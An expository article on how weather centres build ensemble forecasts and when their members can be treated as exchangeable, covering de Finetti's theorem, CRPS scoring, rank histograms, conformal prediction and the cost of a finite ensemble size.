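# Exchangeability of perturbed members in ensemble weather forecasts

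## How weather ensembles are made and read as probabilities

An ensemble weather forecast is a set of forecasts for the same places and times. A weather centre makes it by running a computer model of the atmosphere many times, with small differences between the runs. Each run is a member of the ensemble. Forecasters usually estimate probabilities by counting members. If 15 of 50 members predict frost in a town on Thursday morning, forecasters put the chance of frost at 30%. Counting this way treats the members as exchangeable, a term from probability theory meaning roughly that it makes no difference which member produced which value.

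One forecast run is not enough because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly. A run starts from an analysis, which is the forecasting centre's best estimate of that state. Data assimilation produces the analysis by combining new observations with an earlier short forecast. Observations contain errors and leave large gaps, and the atmosphere amplifies small errors, so two runs that start almost alike can put a storm in different countries a week later. The model adds further errors because it only approximates clouds, turbulence and many other processes.

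The *IFS Documentation* (2026), the technical manual of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes the growth of forecast uncertainty geometrically. A model state consists of roughly a billion numbers, so each possible state is a point in a space with about a billion dimensions. The plausible starting states form a ball around the analysis. In the first days of the forecast, the ball stretches into an ellipsoid because errors grow faster in some directions than in others. It then bends out of shape and eventually covers every state the climate allows, when the forecast no longer has any predictive value. On some days the states stay close together for a week, and on others they scatter within two or three days. An ensemble samples a few dozen of these states, whereas a single run follows only one and can't show how quickly they will scatter.

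### The control member and the perturbed members

Most ensembles contain one control member, which starts from the unaltered analysis and uses the model's standard physics. The perturbed members start from altered states, use altered physics, or both. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of the centre's user guide, each perturbed member has lower skill than the control when averaged over many forecasts. This is expected because a perturbed member starts from the best estimate plus a deliberate error. If the added error has the same typical size as the analysis error and is independent of it, the perturbed member's mean squared error at the start is twice the control's. ECMWF nonetheless asks users to regard the control as "an equally valid member" of the ensemble, and on any one day a perturbed member may well be more accurate.

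With 50 members and a billion dimensions, the choice of perturbations matters a great deal. Purely random perturbations could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow, and the members would then stay close together even when the forecast was very uncertain.

Breeding, which Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay developed for the American ensemble in the early 1990s, uses the model to find the growing directions. The centre adds a small random disturbance to the analysis, runs the model for some hours from both the disturbed and undisturbed states, and takes the difference between the results. It shrinks this difference back to the original size, adds it to the next analysis and repeats the cycle. After a few days the difference consists mostly of structures that have recently been growing fast, and meteorologists call it a bred vector. The American centre added each bred vector to the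 analysis for one member and subtracted it for a partner. It has since changed methods, and the *GEFS Office Hours slides* (2023) from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) show members of its Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) starting from six-hour forecasts of an ensemble Kalman filter, a form of ensemble data assimilation.

Bred vectors reflect growth that has already happened, whereas singular vectors are the disturbances that will grow most over a chosen period ahead. Let x be a small disturbance of the starting state and L the linear operator that carries it forward in time. The leading singular vector maximises the ratio

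‖Lx‖² / ‖x‖²,

the next one maximises the same ratio among disturbances orthogonal to the leading one, and so on. ECMWF looks 48 hours ahead, measures the size of a disturbance by its total energy, and computes 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, plus five for each of several regions around tropical cyclones. It then draws random coefficients from a Gaussian distribution and adds the vectors together in those proportions. The width of that Gaussian contains a factor that the centre sets empirically, at a value that gives the ensemble adequate spread. So the spread is in part a tuned quantity, and one should not read it as a pure estimate of how wrong the analysis is.

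Ensemble data assimilation produces multiple analyses by repeating the assimilation with different perturbations. ECMWF runs 50 of these assimilations in parallel. According to ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)*, each one uses observations with added random noise, whose size matches the centre's estimate of the real observation errors. Each also uses a perturbed model and perturbed soil moisture, sea-surface temperature and sea ice. If all these error estimates were right, the resulting analyses would be scattered in the same way as the true analysis errors. The estimates are evidently not quite right, because perturbations made this way grow too little during the forecast, so ECMWF also adds singular-vector perturbations.

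There is also a problem of timing. The assimilation ensemble finishes too late for the forecast, so ECMWF takes six-hour forecasts from the previous round and shifts them towards the newest analysis. Before it adds the singular vectors, perturbed member k starts from

x_k = e_k + F(a − ē),

where e_k is the k-th of those short forecasts, ē is their mean, a is the control's analysis, and F is a filter that keeps only the large scales. The filter is new in 2026. Without it, as ECMWF shows for Cyclone Freddy in February 2023, some members started with a tropical cyclone that had two centres.

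### Random physics and learned models

Perturbing the initial conditions does not account for errors in the model itself. The model represents processes smaller than its grid, such as convection, with parametrizations, which are simplified formulas for their average effect within a grid box. Since November 2024 ECMWF has represented the uncertainty in these formulas by randomly varying 27 elements within them. Each element has its own probability distribution and its own random pattern over the globe, with components that vary over distances of 1,000 and 3,000 km and over periods of 3 and 30 days. A member might have slightly too strong convection over the Atlantic for some days and slightly too weak convection over India. Canada's ensemble also uses randomly perturbed parameters. The British ensemble perturbs the rates of change that the parametrizations produce and randomly returns some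 kinetic energy to the flow.

Machine-learned weather models can also generate ensemble members. Such a model learns from decades of past analyses to compute the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. If it includes a source of random numbers, each new draw gives a new member. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) describe ECMWF's learned ensemble, which injects noise into the model's central layers. Each random seed produces a different member, so ECMWF can make as many members as it wants. The control forecast starts from the unperturbed analysis but still includes this noise, so only its starting state is unperturbed.

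The randomness can enter in other places. GenCast, a model from Google DeepMind, builds each forecast step by gradually refining a field of pure noise. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) uses dropout, which disables a random selection of the network's internal connections at every 12-hour step. Dropout is crude, but the resulting differences between members behaved much as they do in a physics-based ensemble. Dropout injected most of its variance in the tropics, but over the next three days the spread in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50°N and only 1.5 at the equator. The learned model amplified differences in the storm tracks, as the real atmosphere does.

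### Ensemble sizes in 2026

The centres publish their own member counts. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* gives them for the American systems, and the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models* gives them for the British ones. The Canadian count is in Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global Ensemble Prediction System* (2010), a catalogue entry that the agency still maintains. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* covers the second version of its learned ensemble, which replaced the first on 12 May 2026.

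| Centre | Ensemble | Members |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Medium-range, to 15 days | 50 perturbed + control |
| ECMWF | Sub-seasonal, to 46 days | 100 perturbed + control |
| ECMWF | AIFS ENS v2 (learned) | 50 perturbed + control |
| NOAA | GEFS (physics-based) | 31 |
| NOAA | AIGEFS (learned) | 31 |
| NOAA | HGEFS (hybrid) | 62, from GEFS and AIGEFS together |
| Met Office | Global | 17 perturbed + control per run; 36 from two runs |
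| Met Office | UK | 18 from six hourly runs |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | GEPS | 20 perturbed + control |

The Met Office reaches its total number of ensemble members by time-lagging, which combines the newest run with earlier ones. Its UK ensemble produces only three members an hour, so 15 of its 18 members come from runs that started one to five hours earlier.

### From members to a predictive distribution

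Suppose a five-member ensemble forecasts noon temperatures of 17, 14, 21, 15 and 18 °C for a town, listed in order of member label. A forecaster can easily turn these into a predictive distribution, meaning a full probability distribution for the coming temperature, by giving each of the M members probability 1/M. The result is the pooled empirical distribution. Here each value gets probability 1/5, and the distribution depends only on the sorted list 14, 15, 17, 18, 21, so the labels no longer matter.

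The probability of exceeding a threshold is the fraction of members above it. Two of the five members exceed 17.5 °C, so the probability of a temperature above that is 40%. No member exceeds 21 °C, which gives a probability of zero, but that zero is not credible because it results from having only five members.

Now let the outcome, the temperature that the station actually measures, be 16 °C. The usual score for a forecast of this kind is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, give its general form: take the forecast's distribution function, subtract the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, square the difference and integrate over all temperatures. Lower is better. For the pooled empirical distribution of members x₁, …, x_M and outcome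 y, the integral reduces to mean absolute differences:

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

With the five members sorted by temperature, their distances from 16 °C are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 5, with a mean of 2.2. The distances between members, added over all ten pairs, total 34. The double sum counts each pair twice, which makes 68, and 68 divided by 2 × 25 is 1.36. The CRPS is therefore 2.2 − 1.36 = 0.84 °C.

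A forecast of only the ensemble mean, 17 °C, would have scored 1, because the CRPS of a single value is its absolute error. The ensemble scored better in this case, but if the outcome had been exactly 17 °C, the single value would have scored a perfect 0 and the ensemble 0.64. Because the better forecast can differ from case to case, forecasters compare average scores over many cases.

### Calibration, sharpness and the rank histogram

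A forecast needs both calibration and sharpness to get a good average score. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so frost should occur on about 40% of the occasions when its forecast probability was 40%. Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distribution, regardless of the outcome. If a forecaster issued the long-term distribution of July temperatures every day in July, the forecasts would be well calibrated in a stable climate but of little use to anyone deciding about tomorrow. Issuing a range of half a degree every day would make the forecasts very sharp, but they would mostly be wrong. Höhlein and colleagues therefore follow Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues, who in 2007 formulated the aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

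To check calibration, forecasters often draw a rank histogram. For each of many forecasts, they sort the members and count where the outcome falls among them. Five members leave six possible positions: below the lowest, in one of the four gaps, or above the highest. For the five members above, an outcome of 16 °C lies between 15 and 17 and adds one to the third position. If the outcome behaves like one more member, each position collects about a sixth of the cases and the histogram is flat. The outcome should then lie within the range of M members in a fraction (M − 1)/(M + 1) of cases, which is 67% for five members and about 96% for 50.

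Departures from flatness usually point to a particular fault, although different faults can produce the same shape:

- A U shape means that the outcome lands too often at or beyond the edges of the ensemble. The members are typically too close together, and the forecast is overconfident.
- A dome means that the outcome lands too often in the middle, which suggests that the members are too far apart.
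- A slope suggests a bias. If measured temperatures pile up in the lowest positions, the ensemble is too warm.

Current ensembles can still have the excessive spread that produces a dome. Lang and Magnusson found that in the first version of ECMWF's learned ensemble, the standard deviation of the members exceeded the typical error of their mean for a range of upper-air variables. They think this is probably because the learned model used starting perturbations from the physics-based ensemble, including the added singular vectors, even though the learned model's forecast errors are smaller.

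The pooled distribution gives member 3, at 21 °C, the same weight as member 1, at 17 °C. The Met Office states the premise in its explanation for the public: "Each ensemble member is equally likely". More exactly, the assumption is that the member labels carry no information about the outcome, so a forecaster who learned which member produced the 21 °C would have no reason to change the forecast.

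## What exchangeability means and how it differs from independence

Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however one relabels them. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values, so it describes how the members vary together as well as how each one varies alone. Let J(x₁, …, x_M) be the probability that member 1 is at most x₁, member 2 at most x₂, and so on. The definition that Bröcker and Kantz give in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting* (2011) is then

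J(x₁, …, x_M) = J(x_π(1), …, x_π(M))

for every permutation π, meaning every reordering of the numbers 1 to M. With two members, the chance that member 1 is below 0 °C while member 2 is below 5 °C must equal the chance that member 2 is below 0 °C while member 1 is below 5 °C.

Any subset of exchangeable members is therefore exchangeable too, and all subsets of the same size have the same joint distribution. Barczy, Páles and Páles (2026), in *Expected loss of quasi-arithmetic means of exchangeable random variables*, prove the second point by swapping labels 1 and 2, which doesn't change the joint distribution. Leaving out the first variable gives members 2, 3, …, M before the swap and members 1, 3, …, M after it, so those two sets have the same joint distribution. Repeating the argument until one member remains shows that all members have the same marginal distribution, the distribution of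 one member considered alone. Stopping at two shows that every pair has the same covariance.

The covariance matrix of 50 arbitrary variables contains 1,275 separate numbers, but if the variables are exchangeable it contains only two, a variance shared by every variable and a covariance shared by every pair. *Increasing NWP Thunderstorm Predictability Using Ensemble Data and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that this pattern held approximately for thunderstorm probabilities computed from the members of a real ensemble.

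Identical marginal distributions don't make variables exchangeable. Suppose each of three members predicts frost with probability 1/2. Members 1 and 2 always agree, and member 3 is independent of both. Then members 1 and 2 both predict frost with probability 1/2, but members 1 and 3 both do so with probability 1/4. Swapping labels 2 and 3 therefore changes the joint distribution, so the members aren't exchangeable.

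Variables that share the same mean, variance and pairwise covariance are called second-order exchangeable, but this does not generally make them exchangeable. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) defines the weaker property by applying the relabelling condition only to means, variances and covariances. A variable that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian variable, but a different distribution, so the two are not exchangeable. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, second-order exchangeability implies full exchangeability, because means and covariances determine the whole distribution.

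### Independent draws from an unknown state

Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. The difference matters for weather ensembles because people usually interpret the members as independent draws from a forecast distribution F_θ, which is determined by the state θ of the forecasting system on each occasion. Bröcker and Kantz call this the Monte Carlo interpretation. Usually nobody can write F_θ down, and it serves only as a way of thinking about the ensemble.

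Suppose the system is in a cold state on half of all winter nights and in a mild state on the other half. Each member predicts frost with probability 0.9 in the cold state and 0.1 in the mild state. Given the state, the members are independent, so the probability that a given pair both predict frost is 0.81 in the cold state and 0.01 in the mild state.

Across all nights, each member predicts frost half the time. If the members were independent, two of them would both predict frost on 25% of nights. They actually do so on 41%, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. If member 1 predicts frost, member 2 does so with probability 0.82, because frost in member 1 is evidence that the system is in its cold state. The members are therefore dependent, but they are still exchangeable. "Frost in member 1 only" and "frost in member 2 only" each have probability 0.09 in both states.

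Bröcker and Kantz show that this holds generally. Given θ, the joint distribution function is the product F_θ(x₁) ⋯ F_θ(x_M). Let G be the distribution of the states, and suppose that one knows only that the state lies in some set T, which might contain all winter states. The joint distribution function is then

(1/c) ∫_T F_θ(x₁) ⋯ F_θ(x_M) dG(θ),

where c is the probability that θ lies in T. In general this integral is not a product of separate functions of x₁, x₂ and so on, so the members are not independent. But reordering the factors doesn't change any of the products inside the integral, so it doesn't change their average either. The same reasoning works if the members are merely exchangeable given θ, since an average of symmetric functions is symmetric.

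Ensemble members are therefore independent only conditional on the full state of the forecasting system, which is typically unavailable. They remain exchangeable under any averaging over states. Bröcker and Kantz conclude that one might as well assume only exchangeability from the start, and argue that little is lost by doing so. They leave aside ensembles built from clearly different models, whose members are distinguishable.

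In the Monte Carlo interpretation, the covariance between two members equals the variance of the mean of F_θ across occasions. Both are 0.16 in the frost example. If the covariance were zero, the mean of F_θ would be the same every night, so the dependence isn't a fault in the ensemble.

### De Finetti's theorem and the urn

If members are independent draws from one distribution given the state, they are exchangeable after averaging over states. Bruno de Finetti proved a converse. If an infinite sequence of random variables is exchangeable, there is a random quantity θ such that, given θ, the variables are independent draws from one distribution F_θ. Anyone who judges an endless supply of members to be exchangeable is therefore committed to the Monte Carlo interpretation, even if they had no state in mind.

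Courbariaux, Barbillon and colleagues (2018), in *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model*, use the theorem to justify a statistical model of weather ensembles. They interpret the hidden quantity θ as a summary of what the members have in common on a given day. This gives θ a physical meaning, but the theorem guarantees only that θ exists.

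The theorem fails for finite sets. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach* (2023) gives a counterexample, an exchangeable pair of variables that is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with probability 1/2 each. If the two were independent draws given θ, each would be 1 with some probability p that depends on θ, and the probability that both are 1 would be the average of p². That average must be zero because the variables are never both 1, so p would always have to be zero and neither variable could ever be 1, but one of them always is.

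Bröcker and Kantz explain the failure with an urn of red and blue balls. Take four balls, two of each colour, and draw two of them:

| Colours drawn, in order | With replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Red, blue | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Blue, red | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Blue, blue | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Drawing balls from an urn of two red and two blue gives exchangeable draws with or without replacement, since red–blue is as likely as blue–red. With replacement, the draws are also independent given the proportion of red balls. Without replacement they aren't, because each red ball drawn makes the next less likely to be red, and the first three draws determine the colour of the fourth. If red counts as 1 and blue as 0, the covariance between two draws without replacement is 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12. Draws that are independent and identically distributed given some θ can't have a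 negative covariance, because their covariance equals the variance of each draw's expected value as θ varies.

If the urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, the chance of a second red ball after a first is 499/999, so it hardly matters whether the first ball is replaced. De Finetti's theorem therefore idealises drawing a few balls from an enormous urn. A large ensemble does not ensure that the theorem nearly holds, because its members may be like draws that nearly empty the urn.

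Persi Diaconis and David Freedman's *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) gives limits on how much the joint distribution of the first k of n exchangeable variables can differ from the closest mixture of independent draws. If each variable can take c different values, the probability of any event differs by at most 2ck/n between the two distributions. For variables with infinitely many possible values, the bound is k(k − 1)/n. For the temperatures of 50 ensemble members, this second bound is 0.01 if the members could belong to an exchangeable set of 245,000. If the set can't be extended beyond those 50 members, the bound is 49, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

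Whether more members could exist depends on how a centre makes them. A learned model can draw any number of members at random from one starting state, and given that state they are independent. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble is more like the small urn in one respect, because the centre subtracts the mean of its 50 short forecasts on the large scales when it shifts them towards the newest analysis. With a perfectly sharp filter, the large-scale deviations from the control's analysis would add up to zero, so 49 of them would determine the last. If the short forecasts are exchangeable, the deviations would be too, but any two would have a correlation of −1/49, or about −0.02. This correlation is small, and the singular-vector perturbations that ECMWF adds afterwards obscure it further.

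### Three claims about members and outcomes

So far the outcome has played no part. Forecasters, however, want to predict the outcome, and "the members are exchangeable" can then mean any of three things:

| Claim | What one can relabel without changing the joint distribution |
|---|---|
| Members are exchangeable among themselves | The members, with the outcome left out of the joint distribution |
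| Labels are uninformative about the outcome | The members, with the outcome included but kept in its place |
| Members are exchangeable with the outcome | The members and the outcome together |

Exchangeability with the outcome implies uninformative labels, and uninformative labels imply that the members are exchangeable among themselves. Neither implication works in reverse.

Exchangeable members can have informative labels. Suppose five members are independent draws from one distribution, and the outcome always equals member 1. The members are exchangeable among themselves, but if they predict 17, 14, 21, 15 and 18 °C, in order of label, anyone who knows the rule should forecast 17 °C with certainty.

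Comparing the members with one another would not reveal this. Courbariaux and colleagues sensibly suggest checking whether each member occupies each position in the sorted ensemble about equally often, but the five members here would pass that check.

In *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, Dirkson and Buehner (2025) assume that the members are exchangeable with one another and infer that every member has the same covariance with the true state. That inference also requires the labels to be uninformative. In the example above, member 1's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, while the other four members have a covariance of zero with the outcome. The paper's later results still hold if equal covariances are added as an assumption, since they need only that equality.

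Climate statisticians distinguish the assumption that models are exchangeable with each other from assumptions about how they relate to the real climate. Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, assume both that the models are exchangeable and that they are "coexchangeable" with the real system. Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* that coexchangeability means every model has the same covariance with the truth. This expresses, in terms of means and covariances, the idea that the models' labels carry no information. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) treats full exchangeability with the real climate as a special case of this framework, in which the real climate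 varies about the models' common mean exactly as the models do.

An ensemble's labels can also be uninformative when its members are not exchangeable with the outcome. For example, if the outcome behaves exactly like another member, adding 2 °C to every ensemble member leaves the labels uninformative but makes every member too warm on average.

A bias like this is easy to spot, but the failure can also be in the way members and outcome vary together. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, write the outcome y and member r on occasion t as

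y_t = μ_y + s_t + ε_t

x_t,r = μ_x + βs_t + η_t,r

Here s_t is a predictable signal that the outcome and all members share, and β is how strongly the members respond to it. The noise terms ε and η are independent of the signal and of one another, and all three quantities are Gaussian with mean zero. Every member follows the same equation, so the labels are uninformative. But the members are exchangeable with the outcome only if μ_x = μ_y, β = 1, and the two kinds of noise have the same variance.

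Suppose the means agree, the signal has variance 4, the outcome's noise has variance 1, β is 1/2, and the members' noise has variance 4. The outcome then has variance 4 + 1 = 5, and each member has variance 1 + 4 = 5, so over many occasions members and outcome have identical distributions. Yet the correlation between two members is only 0.2, while the correlation between each member and the outcome is 0.4, so the ensemble predicts the real atmosphere better than it predicts its own members.

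Siegert and colleagues found evidence of such a mismatch in Met Office seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation for 1992–2011. This pattern of pressure differences influences European winters. They concluded with over 99% certainty that the ratio of signal to noise was smaller in the forecasts than in the observations. The forecasts had skill, but the individual members were not realistic scenarios. However, the result depends on a model that assumes exchangeable members, and *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) notes that Siegert and colleagues raised the possibility that this ensemble's members were not exactly exchangeable.

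### Random relabelling

One can make any ensemble exchangeable by shuffling its labels. Choose one of the M! permutations at random, without looking at the members or the outcome, and renumber the members accordingly. The new joint distribution is the average of the old one over all permutations:

J*(y, x₁, …, x_M) = (1/M!) Σ_π J(y, x_π(1), …, x_π(M)),

where J now includes the outcome y. Relabelling the members again only changes the order of the terms in the sum. After the shuffle, the members are exchangeable among themselves and their labels are uninformative about the outcome. This is true even if one member is the control, or if half of the members come from a different model. The members do not become exchangeable with the outcome, however, because a shuffle can't remove a bias of 2 °C.

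The shuffle works by discarding information. In the example where the outcome always equals member 1, someone who sees only the shuffled values knows that one of the five is correct but not which one. Their best forecast is the pooled empirical distribution, whereas the original labels would have allowed a perfect forecast.

Shuffling the members of an ensemble makes them exchangeable even if their original labels were informative. Whether the members were exchangeable before shuffling depends on what a forecaster knows about the labels, so Courbariaux and colleagues define exchangeability in terms of belief, saying that the labelling "has no impact on our prior beliefs". Two forecasters can reasonably disagree about whether the same 20 columns of numbers are exchangeable if only one of them knows that the even-numbered columns come from a different model.

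Whether members are judged exchangeable usually depends on how the centre made the ensemble. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) treats members as exchangeable if they differ only by random perturbations of the initial conditions. It treats the members of the University of Washington ensemble as non-exchangeable because each takes its initial and boundary conditions from a different source. Researchers sometimes choose members to make exchangeability more plausible. Astfalck and colleagues used only one simulation from each climate-modelling group, since two from the same group would probably resemble each other more than simulations from different groups.

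### Exchangeable members and exchangeable forecast cases

Exchangeability can also apply to successive forecast cases, labelled by date. *Definition of Term*, in the documentation for the software package mogp-emulator, illustrates this use with 100 coin tosses. If the tosses are exchangeable, the order of heads and tails should not affect what one believes about the coin. When past and future observations are exchangeable in this sense, one can learn about the future from the past.

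Exchangeability of members doesn't imply exchangeability of cases. An ensemble's members can be exchangeable every day of the year even if its January forecasts differ systematically from its July forecasts. Conversely, the days of a single season might be roughly exchangeable even though one member is always the control.

Member labels can also connect one case to another. Suppose a centre has 50 versions of its model and assigns them to the labels at random at the start of a season. The labels are uninformative on the first day, but if member 7 keeps the same version all season, a forecaster can gradually learn that its forecasts are too cold. *Calibration of medium-range metocean forecasts for the North Sea* (2025) therefore uses a definition that covers several cases, in which member 7 today must be no more closely associated with member 7 on another day than with member 8 on that day.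 Under that condition it makes no sense to use individual members as predictors, and the paper's statistical models use only the ensemble mean and standard deviation.

Conformal prediction methods commonly rely on exchangeable cases. The basic method puts an interval around a single-valued forecast, using one of the larger absolute errors of past forecasts as the half-width. For 90% coverage and 730 past cases, that is the 658th smallest error. If the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 731 ranks, and the interval contains the outcome with a probability of at least 658/731, or just over 90%. *Conformal time series decomposition with component-wise exchangeability* (2024) states that the past cases and the new case must be exchangeable as one set. The method makes no assumption about ensemble members, and it works for a forecast that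 has none.

Weather forecasts don't meet this requirement, because they have seasons, trends and errors that persist from one day to the next. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, measured the consequences for global temperature forecasts, using data from 2017–2018 to set the intervals and data from 2019–2021 to test them. Intervals fitted separately at each grid point came close to their intended 90% coverage on average. But a miss was more likely to be followed by another at the same place the next day than it was after Mariya shuffled the order of the days. Exchangeable days can include misses too, but shuffling them would have made no systematic difference to how often one miss followed another.

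*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) defends the assumption for weather by treating each forecast as a separate problem with its own starting state, so that a forecast starting on 3 January is independent of one starting on 1 January. This argument is weak because, although the computer runs are separate, both start from the same evolving atmosphere, and a weather pattern that is hard to predict can last for several days. The paper also has to assume that the climate changes little between the years used for fitting and those used for prediction.

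Other methods make weaker assumptions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to weight past cases differently, update the collection of errors and adjust the target coverage as outcomes arrive. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch and colleagues, 2026) applies a method that adjusts over time to three learned ensembles, including ECMWF's AIFS ENS. The evaluation covers 2021–2024, but ECMWF had fine-tuned AIFS ENS on data that included 2021–2023. The model's errors could therefore be smaller in those years than in 2024, which would make the cases non-exchangeable even if the weather itself had been stable.

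## When equal-weight pooling is justified, and what a finite ensemble costs

A forecaster who gives each of M members probability 1/M ignores the labels, and also takes the members' values as they are, without shifting, stretching or smoothing them. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. The labels are uninformative about the outcome, so a forecaster loses nothing on average by ignoring them.
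2. The members are exchangeable with the outcome, so their values need no correction for bias or spread.
3. There are enough members that the gaps between them, and the empty ranges below the lowest and above the highest, do little harm.

### Averaging over the labels

Take any rule that turns labelled members into a forecast distribution. It might give member 1 extra weight, for example, or use only member 7. Let F(u) be the probability that the rule assigns to an outcome of at most u, and let F_π(u) be the probability it assigns after someone relabels the members with the permutation π. Averaging over all M! permutations gives a new forecast that no longer depends on the labels:

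F̄(u) = (1/M!) Σ_π F_π(u).

For any set of numbers, the squared distance from their mean to a target equals their average squared distance from the target minus their variance. Here the numbers are the values F_π(u), and the target is the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. Integrating over u gives

CRPS(F̄, y) = (1/M!) Σ_π CRPS(F_π, y) − D,

D = (1/M!) Σ_π ∫ (F_π(u) − F̄(u))² du.

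D can't be negative, so the averaged forecast scores at least as well as the relabelled forecasts do on average. That is, the CRPS is convex in the forecast distribution. This holds for every outcome and requires no assumption about the members.

The assumption enters when one takes expected values. If the labels are uninformative, members and outcome have the same joint distribution after any relabelling, so every relabelled forecast has the same expected CRPS as the original one. Therefore

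E CRPS(F̄, y) = E CRPS(F, y) − E D.

Averaging over the labels can't worsen the expected CRPS, and it improves the score unless the rule already ignored the labels.

Suppose two members predict 15 and 18 °C, the outcome is 16 °C, and the rule uses only member 1. The rule scores 1 if member 1 predicts 15 °C and 2 if it predicts 18 °C, which averages 1.5. The averaged forecast gives each value probability 1/2 and scores 0.75. The rule can still score better on a single day. If member 1 predicts 15 °C and the outcome is 15 °C, the rule scores 0, the best possible score.

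A result from Bröcker and Kantz explains why this works. If the members are exchangeable, then given their sorted values, all M! ways of labelling those values are equally likely. The averaged forecast is therefore the rule's expected output given the values but not the labels. Any difference between F and F̄ comes from the labels, which are uninformative and so only add noise. The Rao–Blackwell theorem improves an estimate in the same way, by averaging out irrelevant detail.

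The argument for equal weights fails if the outcome always equals member 1. Putting all the weight on member 1 then gives a CRPS of 0 every day, and averaging it with other members makes the forecast worse. The exchangeability premise must also cover past data if the pooling rule uses them, because past forecasts may have shown which member tends to forecast temperatures that are too low.

### Forecasts that ignore labels

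If the original rule gives the members fixed weights, averaging over the labels makes the weights equal, because each value receives each weight equally often. The pooled empirical distribution is therefore the best fixed weighting when labels are uninformative. But many other forecasts also don't depend on the labels. One could fit a Gaussian curve to the members' mean and standard deviation, subtract 2 °C from every member before pooling, or issue the long-term distribution for July. Averaging over the labels leaves each of these forecasts unchanged, so the averaging argument gives no reason to prefer one over another.

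Using the raw member values without correction requires the members to be exchangeable with the outcome. If every member is 2 °C too warm on average, subtracting 2 °C from each will usually give a better forecast distribution.

Even then, a smooth curve fitted to a small ensemble can do better than the raw members. Craig (2023) fitted a Gaussian to a 50-member ensemble of wind forecasts. The estimate was comparable to a Gaussian fitted to 100,000 members, and much better than the estimate from the raw 50. The fitted curve fills the gaps between members and extends beyond the highest and lowest, but it helps only if its shape is roughly right. A Gaussian would fit daily rainfall poorly, because many days have no rain and rainfall can't be negative.

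Reordering the members cannot change the pooled empirical distribution, which depends only on their sorted values. It can't change the ensemble mean, the rank histogram or the CRPS either. Order can affect other operations:

- **Choosing a subset.** The first ten members of an ensemble may differ systematically from the next ten.
- **Treating members as separate predictors.** A regression with one coefficient per member gives different forecasts if someone swaps two columns after fitting it.
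- **Combining several quantities.** If someone reorders the members at one station but not at another, each station keeps its own distribution, but the chance of frost at both stations may change.
- **Following a label through time.** Estimating member 7's typical error requires that label 7 mean the same thing on every date.

### Outcomes beyond the highest and lowest members

Suppose now that the members are exchangeable with the outcome and that ties have probability zero. The M members and the outcome make M + 1 values, and all (M + 1)! orderings of them are equally likely. In M! of these orderings, the outcome takes a particular position, so each position has probability

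M!/(M + 1)! = 1/(M + 1).

The outcome lies outside the ensemble if it ranks lowest or highest, which has probability 2/(M + 1). This is 2/11, or 18.2%, for 10 members and 2/51, or 3.9%, for 50. With one forecast a day, the outcome would lie outside the ensemble on about 66 days a year with 10 members and 14 with 50.

The pooled empirical distribution gives zero probability to outcomes outside the ensemble's range. Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would miss these outcomes just as often, so they don't indicate a fault. A forecaster shouldn't rule out an outcome just because no member predicts it. With 50 members and no other information, the chance of an outcome above the highest member is about 2%.

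Learned models have made much larger ensembles practical. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, ran 7,424 members from each day of summer 2023. They chose that size because, if the tails of the forecast distribution are Gaussian, the most extreme of about 7,000 members lies four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 2.5 for 50 members. The outcome would fall outside the range of a calibrated ensemble of 7,424 members about once in 3,700 forecasts. As expected, fewer outcomes fell outside the huge ensemble than outside smaller ones. However, adding members reduces only the sampling error, so even thousands of runs won't include a heatwave stronger than the model can produce.

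### How the expected CRPS depends on ensemble size

A finite ensemble also has a worse CRPS than a larger one made in the same way. Let A be the expected distance between a member and the outcome, and Δ the expected distance between two different members. The CRPS of the pooled empirical distribution is the average distance between members and outcome, minus 1/(2M²) times the sum of all distances between members. That sum has M² terms, but M of them compare a member with itself and are zero. Its expected value is therefore M(M − 1)Δ, and the expected CRPS is

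C_M = A − (M − 1)Δ/(2M) = C_∞ + Δ/(2M),

where C_∞ = A − Δ/2 is the expected score of an infinite ensemble.

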